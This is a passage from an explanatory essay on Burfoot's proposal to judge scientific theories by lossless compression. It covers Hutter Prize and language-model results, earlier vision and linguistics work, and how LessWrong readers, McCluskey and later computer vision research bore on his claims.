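| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 |
| cmix v21 | Mixed predictors | 108,244,767 |
| fx2-cmix | Mixed predictors, tuned to enwik9 | 110,351,665 |
| gzip | References to repeated strings | 322,630,796 |

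The figure for fx2-cmix is slightly lower than its prize score because the benchmark does not count the compressor's size. The full cmix took about a week and 31 GB of memory, far beyond the prize's limits.

Tommy He of Tufa Labs then took second place on 7 September 2026 with a total of 105,388,353 bytes. His Transformer has 163 million weights but starts from a smaller network that he trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 MB (He, 2026, *tufazip*). Those 4.33 MB count towards the score, so the starting network helps only if it saves more than that in the encoded text. The program needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week, according to Downing (2026) in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. Downing reported that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, though none relied on a neural network alone.

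These results count against Burfoot's explanation, because language models do very well on the file even though it still contains the markup. A shortage of computing power seems to have limited them more than the tags did. However, the hybrids' lead suggests that other kinds of predictor still capture something that a network learning from a single gigabyte misses.

### Why large language models cannot win

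A large language model already trained on much of the internet would predict enwik9 better still, but the decompressor would have to include its weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A decompressor larger than the current record of 110.8 MB cannot win, even if it predicts every byte perfectly.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* works out how much text such a model would need. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits on each byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model breaks even after

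8 × 10¹² / 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or 800 TB, which is 800,000 times the size of enwik9. The result depends heavily on the assumed saving. If the larger model saved half a bit per byte, it would break even after 16 TB.

Burfoot anticipated this problem by demanding vast databases. He thought a model of 10⁸ bits worthwhile for a photograph collection about a hundred times the size of enwik9. By his reasoning, the remedy is to enlarge the database and keep counting the program's size. The essay instead recommends ignoring program size and having programs predict edits that people make to Wikipedia after the programs are submitted, so that nobody could store the answers in advance.

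Mahoney had argued in 2006 against using more than a gigabyte of text, which is roughly as much language as a person takes in over a lifetime. He thought that with a much larger collection, a program could simply count how often each sentence occurred, and the resulting models would be worse. The success of language models trained on far more text supports Burfoot on this point.

A large model could also compete under the CRM without including its weights, by the same method as nncp. The model would train on each passage of a huge collection exactly once, and the number of bits it needs to encode each passage would be recorded just before it trains on that passage. The sum of these bit counts, plus the length of the training program, is a valid net codelength for the whole collection. Decoding would require repeating the entire training run, but the CRM sets no limit on computing time. Hutter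 also recommends this kind of compression for large models.

### A text model on images and sound

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. Excluding the size of the model itself, Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG reduced the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a standard format for lossless audio, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent.

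If the model's size is counted, PNG and FLAC easily beat Chinchilla. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so its total is about 140 times the size of the raw data. On a large enough database, though, Chinchilla would win. It saves about 0.15 bytes more than PNG on each byte of image data, so at the same rate it would break even after roughly 930 GB, only about nine times the size of Burfoot's photograph collection. For speech, it would break even after about a terabyte.

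Burfoot had expected a text compressor to fail on images and speech, but Chinchilla did not. On databases as vast as he wanted, it would beat PNG and FLAC, two widely used specialised formats, even with its 140 GB of weights included. However, specialists could write much better compressors than these, especially if they were also allowed 140 GB. The experiment shows that a general predictor can do well on unfamiliar data, but not whether it would beat the best compressor specialists could write.

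### Compression and ability

Language models provide much better evidence for the Reusability Hypothesis than the prize winners do. In their main stage of training, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text. The loss, which measures their prediction errors, is the average codelength per piece. Pretraining therefore directly improves their ability to encode text in few bits, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. Models trained this way have proved useful for translation, programming and many other tasks.

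He's article also cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), in which Huang and colleagues found that language models that compress outside text better also tend to score higher on tests of ability. The correlation was strong, but it doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, since more computing power or better training data could improve both. Huang and colleagues also measured compression by codelength alone, without adding the size of the model.

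Isaac Liao and colleagues tried compression with almost no data. Their system, CompressARC, applies the MDL principle to visual puzzles by training a small network from scratch on each one. According to ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on these puzzles, it solved about 20 to 34 per cent of the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 4 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Other systems have scored much higher, but CompressARC used no pretraining or outside data.

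AI companies now use codelength to track their own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its successive base models predicted text they had not seen, in this case the company's own code. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average codelength, so the two rise and fall together. OpenAI guards against memorisation by testing on unseen text, whereas Burfoot did so by including the program's length in the total codelength.

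Burfoot's expectations for language research were partly right. He predicted that a specialised compressor for clean text would amount to a language model and would probably be reusable, and language models are now widely reused. But he also expected researchers to fill in their dictionary-like theories of language by studying the data themselves. Large language models instead acquired their huge store of facts through a general learning method, as Mahoney and Hutter had hoped, and nobody can look up a fact in their weights as they could in a dictionary.

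## What did Burfoot claim was new, and how did others judge the claim?

Burfoot did not claim to have invented the scoring rule. In a note on his second LessWrong post, he warned readers who knew Kolmogorov complexity and MML that the post had few new ideas for its length. In another note, he credited MDL, Mahoney's essay on text compression and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. He said the new ideas were mostly about the method's implications, which he would cover in later posts.

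In his 2010 paper, Burfoot describes his central contribution as a version of the scientific method for computer vision researchers, based on large-scale lossless compression. They would study the contents of photographs as physicists study matter, and compete to compress large collections of photographs. His book makes the same proposal for linguistics. When LessWrong readers complained that they already knew these ideas, he replied that nobody in computer vision thought about "large scale lossless compression of natural images".

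### Earlier work on vision

Vision researchers had been using description length for about twenty years. Yvan Leclerc applied it to dividing images into regions in 1989, and Zhu and Yuille did so again in 1996. Zhu and Yuille gave each region of an image a cost of

λ − log P(pixels | region's model) + (μ/2) × boundary length,

and looked for the division with the lowest total. Here λ is the fixed cost of describing one region's model, and μ sets the price of its boundary. Suppose a program splits a region of 10,000 pixels in two, and the separate models save half a bit on each pixel. The split saves 5,000 bits and is worthwhile if the new boundary and the extra model cost less than that.

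Burfoot cites both works, but he objects that Zhu and Yuille used compression only as a trick for getting good segmentations. They reported no compression rates and showed segmentations of only a few images. They also based the number of bits for a boundary on its length, although listing the corners of a polygon might take fewer bits. He argues that competing for the shortest code would have forced them to ask whether dividing an image into regions is a good way to describe it.

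The difference is real because a researcher who wants attractive segmentations can set λ and μ by taste, whereas testing on a large shared database would show which settings and which kinds of region save the most bits.

The idea that compression could reveal the structure of a scene was not new either. In 1994, the mathematician David Mumford applied it to a pair of images from the left and right eyes. If each pixel takes d bits, sending both images takes 2d bits for each pair of matching pixels. A sender could instead transmit the left image, the small shift between matching points (e bits) and a correction (f bits), which saves bits whenever e + f is less than d. With d = 8, e = 2 and f = 3, the total falls from 16 bits to 13. The shift depends on how far away an object is, so searching for a shorter code leads to the discovery of depth. Burfoot quotes this argument at length and credits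 Mumford with it.

His proposal for training face detectors seems more original. A program encodes each patch of a photograph twice, once with a general method and once with a model of faces. If the general method takes 4,000 bits and the face model takes 3,200, the patch gets a "virtual label" of +800. A detector can learn from such labels without anyone marking faces by hand, but their quality depends on the face model. If that model also encoded footballs in fewer bits than the general method, the detector would learn to find footballs as well.

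Among machine learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton came closest to Burfoot's approach, and Burfoot names him as a strong influence. Hinton argued that a program should learn to generate images before it learns to recognise them. In the wake-sleep algorithm, which he developed with colleagues, a neural network alternates between interpreting real data and generating imitations, and improves by comparing the two. Hinton, Osindero and Teh had already argued, as Burfoot did, that raw images can support far larger models than labels can.

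Burfoot added a contest and specialised data. He says Hinton's group built general-purpose tools and tested them on whatever datasets were available, such as handwritten digits. Burfoot wanted researchers to assemble a database about one subject, study its peculiarities and compete to compress it.

### Earlier work on language

Burfoot's claim to novelty is weaker in linguistics. He calls statistical language modelling the existing research most similar to his proposal. Ronald Rosenfeld, whose 1996 paper influenced Burfoot, added predictors to a model of English and checked whether each one lowered the average codelength. If it did, the predictor had captured a real regularity in the text. One kind of predictor raised the probability of a word such as "bond" once "stock" had appeared.

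Burfoot complained that language modellers did not pursue such regularities for their own sake, because they mainly wanted better speech recognition, and that they left out the size of the model. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has 10¹⁵ possible parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. He overstated this problem, since a program has to store only the word triples that occur, and a billion words of text contain at most a billion of them.

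Burfoot said the Hutter Prize was the only systematic attempt at large-scale compression before his. Mahoney had already stated that the prize and his own benchmark were meant to encourage research in natural language processing, so using a compression contest to advance language research was not new either.

Burfoot's reference list omits other linguistic work that came close to his proposal. In 2001, John Goldsmith used description length to find stems and suffixes in raw text. The eight words "walk", "walks", "walked", "walking", "jump", "jumps", "jumped" and "jumping" contain 44 letters. A list of the two stems and three suffixes needs only 14, plus some bits to record which stems take which suffixes. A program that looks for the shorter description can therefore discover English suffixes without being taught any grammar.

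Gerry Wolff went further and treated parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, as compression. *Natural Language Processing as Information Compression* describes this work as part of a research programme that treats all computing and formal reasoning as compression. When someone brought up Wolff's work in an online discussion, Burfoot replied only that lots of people promoted the compression idea.

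Burfoot disputed Noam Chomsky's argument that statistics could not reveal grammar. Chomsky's example, "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but extremely improbable. Burfoot replied that a sword falling out of the sky is also extremely improbable, yet the laws of physics allow it, and physicists still discovered those laws by observation.

He illustrates the point with the rule that English sentences have verbs. Suppose a model gives a fifth of its probability to strings without a verb, but only one real sentence in a hundred lacks one. Correcting the model saves about 0.31 bits on each sentence with a verb and adds about 4.3 bits to each sentence without one. The average saving is about 0.26 bits per sentence, or 260,000 bits over a million sentences, which could offset the bits needed to encode a list of verbs. Burfoot admits that compression would miss any structure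 that people accept as grammatical but never use.

In the discussion where Wolff's work came up, one participant doubted that thinking about compression would help solve parsing, because language models were already "the bedrock of the field". But he thought that comparing rival grammars by how well they compressed text was a very good idea.

Burfoot also made a testable prediction about a hypothetical small community on the margins of linguistics that worked only on compressing English. Once the community had a strong theory, it would get dramatically better results than other researchers in parsing, translation and telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words. If the theory proved useless for anything but compression, he said, people should abandon his approach.

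Burfoot later said he was doing this research, which he called "comperical linguistics", but he does not seem to have published a compressor, benchmark or codelength from it. Academic papers that cite his 2010 paper or his book are hard to find. The language models that now do well at such tasks came from mainstream machine learning, not from a community of this kind.

### The response on LessWrong

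The most persistent critic in 2010 complained that Burfoot had spent more than 5,000 words restating MML, which most of the site's readers already accepted. He thought a single article could have explained MML and shown how computer vision ignored it. He also pointed out that Hutter and others had known these ideas for years without producing a machine as intelligent as a three-year-old. Another reader voted for the second post after reading its one-sentence summary and saw no need to read the rest.

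Others liked the posts. One called the second an excellent introduction to MML, but advised Burfoot to say at the start that the material was standard. A few said some or all of it was new to them, and several enjoyed the story of Sophie and the shaman.

One supporter was shocked that anyone disagreed, because "any model useful for AI does compression, period". The critic replied that every model compresses, useful or not, and asked how thinking about compression would help anyone develop AI. The supporter pointed to Hinton's networks, which learn features that compress their input and then turn out to be good for classifying it. A third reader added that minimising the information in a network's output could not be the goal on its own, since a network that always gave the same answer would do that perfectly.

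Another reader wanted to see a real case in which the method had led to progress. Burfoot had none, and this remained the strongest objection to the series. The reader also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could turn the major theories of linguistics into compressors that would satisfy those theories' supporters.

Burfoot and one reader disagreed about whether understanding a picture would help a program compress it losslessly. The reader doubted that even a human-level description of an image would save many bits. He expected a compression contest to encourage work on general data compression, and little work on AI, for at least a few years. Burfoot called the idea that understanding would help "the key assumption". He did not expect the approach to work on arbitrary images at first, but he thought it would work on the roadside video.

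Someone else objected that real video contains too many stray pixel values. Other readers answered that a program could draw the scene from a three-dimensional model and then send a list of corrections, which would take fewer bits than the raw pixels. This is correct if the model is good, but the corrections could still make up most of the file. Suppose that each pixel takes 8 bits and that camera noise typically shifts its brightness by two levels. The noise alone takes about 3 bits per pixel to record, however well the program models cars. If a simple compressor already reaches 4 bits per pixel, a perfect model of the cars can save only about one more. On a vast database, saving one bit per pixel would easily decide a contest, but researchers might save part of it more quickly by modelling the camera's noise.

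Several readers preferred lossy compression, which discards detail that people do not notice. JPEG, the common format for photographs, can shrink an image by 90 per cent this way. The critic who had objected to Burfoot's length defended him, arguing that anyone can make a lossy method lossless by appending the exceptions. The reply was that this is a poor way to judge JPEG, which succeeds because it leaves the exceptions out. Burfoot gives a good reason for counting the exceptions in the score. A person has to decide whether a lossy result looks good enough, and Burfoot wanted to remove that kind of judgment.

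Another reader accepted the mathematics but thought researchers would make faster progress by working on vision directly. Burfoot replied that the field's evaluation methods were "truly terrible" and that almost all of its tasks could be restated as compression. The reader admitted to knowing little about vision and deferred to him.

Someone also suggested multiplying the length of the program by the length of the data, instead of adding them, to penalise complicated theories more. Someone pointed out that a researcher could then lower the product by moving information from one file to the other. Program and data lengths of 50 and 50 have a product of 2,500, while lengths of 1 and 99 have a product of 99. Both pairs add up to 100, so moving information between the files gains nothing when the lengths are added.

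### Peter McCluskey's review

Peter McCluskey gave the most detailed assessment in a 2016 review of the draft book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thought the CRM and the usual view of science mostly led to the same results, but the CRM gave a better perspective. He liked the method's clear scoring and its use of unlabelled data, and concluded that the draft was "a pretty good book".

He had first thought the method was good but not very novel. He changed his mind when he tried to invent examples of overfitting under the CRM and kept drifting back towards ordinary methods, which convinced him that the approach was harder and stranger than he had expected. He also thought Burfoot was more ambitious than others with similar ideas. In his view, Hinton's work lacked the focus on objective measurement, and the Hutter Prize was almost the same method but used only "one medium-quality database".

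McCluskey thought Burfoot exaggerated the benefits. In a table in the book, Burfoot states that fraud and manual overfitting (tuning a method by hand until it does well on known data) "cannot occur" under the CRM. McCluskey replied that someone could hide code in a decompressor to fetch the answers from an outside database. A referee could prevent this trick by running the program offline.

McCluskey was also puzzled that the book said so little about the choice between lossless and lossy compression, until he realised that a good lossy compressor could be converted into a lossless one. After Burfoot responded on the Ozora Research site, McCluskey agreed that lossless compression was the right way to compare theories. He still wanted to express theories in a simpler form that people could understand, and to convert them into compressors only for scoring.

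McCluskey's doubts about overfitting came from his work with stock market data. He had gigabytes of it, but his records made events like the dot-com bubble appear to happen once every two decades, whereas history suggested to him that they happened about once a century. Net codelength can hardly separate these two theories. For one bubble in twenty years, a yearly chance of 1 in 20 gives a codelength of about 5.7 bits, and a chance of 1 in 100 gives about 6.9. The first theory, which McCluskey thought wrong, therefore wins, but by only 1.2 bits. More records of the same twenty years would not help, because they would make the database larger without adding another bubble.

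McCluskey suspected that he would need a much larger database of human behaviour, and that a model of bubbles might emerge from it as a side effect. He expected automatic compression of his own data to reveal many obvious facts, such as that Wells Fargo and Bank of America are similar, and some useful similarities he had overlooked between companies.

### What happened in computer vision

In 2010, one LessWrong reader recommended a different remedy for the field's problems. He wanted more shared data and published programs, in addition to the small competitions that AI researchers already held, which were usually scored by agreement with human labels. Computer vision researchers did roughly this. The ImageNet contest, which began that year, gave them about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students won it with a neural network whose error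 rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon adopted similar networks.

Burfoot had expected labelled data to remain too scarce and expensive for complex models. Naming one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so all the ImageNet labels come to about 12 million bits. The winning network had some 60 million adjustable weights, which take up about 1.9 billion bits at ordinary precision, 160 times as much as the labels. By Burfoot's reasoning about labelled data, the model was far too large for the labels to justify, yet it did very well on photographs it had never seen. Hinton's team knew that the labels provided too few bits to prevent overfitting, so they reduced it by training on altered copies of the images and randomly switching off parts of the network.

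The calculation is stronger evidence against Burfoot's pessimism about labels than against the CRM. Under the CRM, a program can encode each label just before training on it, as nncp does with text, so it never has to store the finished weights.

Burfoot's criticism of how vision researchers divided up their work has held up better. They had been studying edges, regions and other components separately, hoping to combine them into useful systems later. Burfoot compared this to preparing for human flight by developing artificial feathers. The new networks learned their own intermediate features from the pixels, without a separately designed edge detector or segmentation program.

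He also doubted that labels could show whether the categories were sound. He imagined an ancient Greek researcher who trains a program to sort objects by how much earth, air, fire and water they contain. The program might agree well with the philosophers who labelled its examples, and nobody would learn that the theory of four elements was false. The ImageNet contest has the same limitation, because it measures agreement with human categories, but those categories were useful enough for the contest to drive rapid progress.

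Large-scale learning from unlabelled images came later. In August 2025, Meta released DINOv3, a vision model with about 7 billion weights trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Such networks learn to give matching descriptions of different crops and altered versions of the same picture. Burfoot was right that unlabelled images could support very large models. But this training rewards a network for ignoring much of the detail that a lossless compressor must encode, and researchers still test the models on labelled benchmarks.
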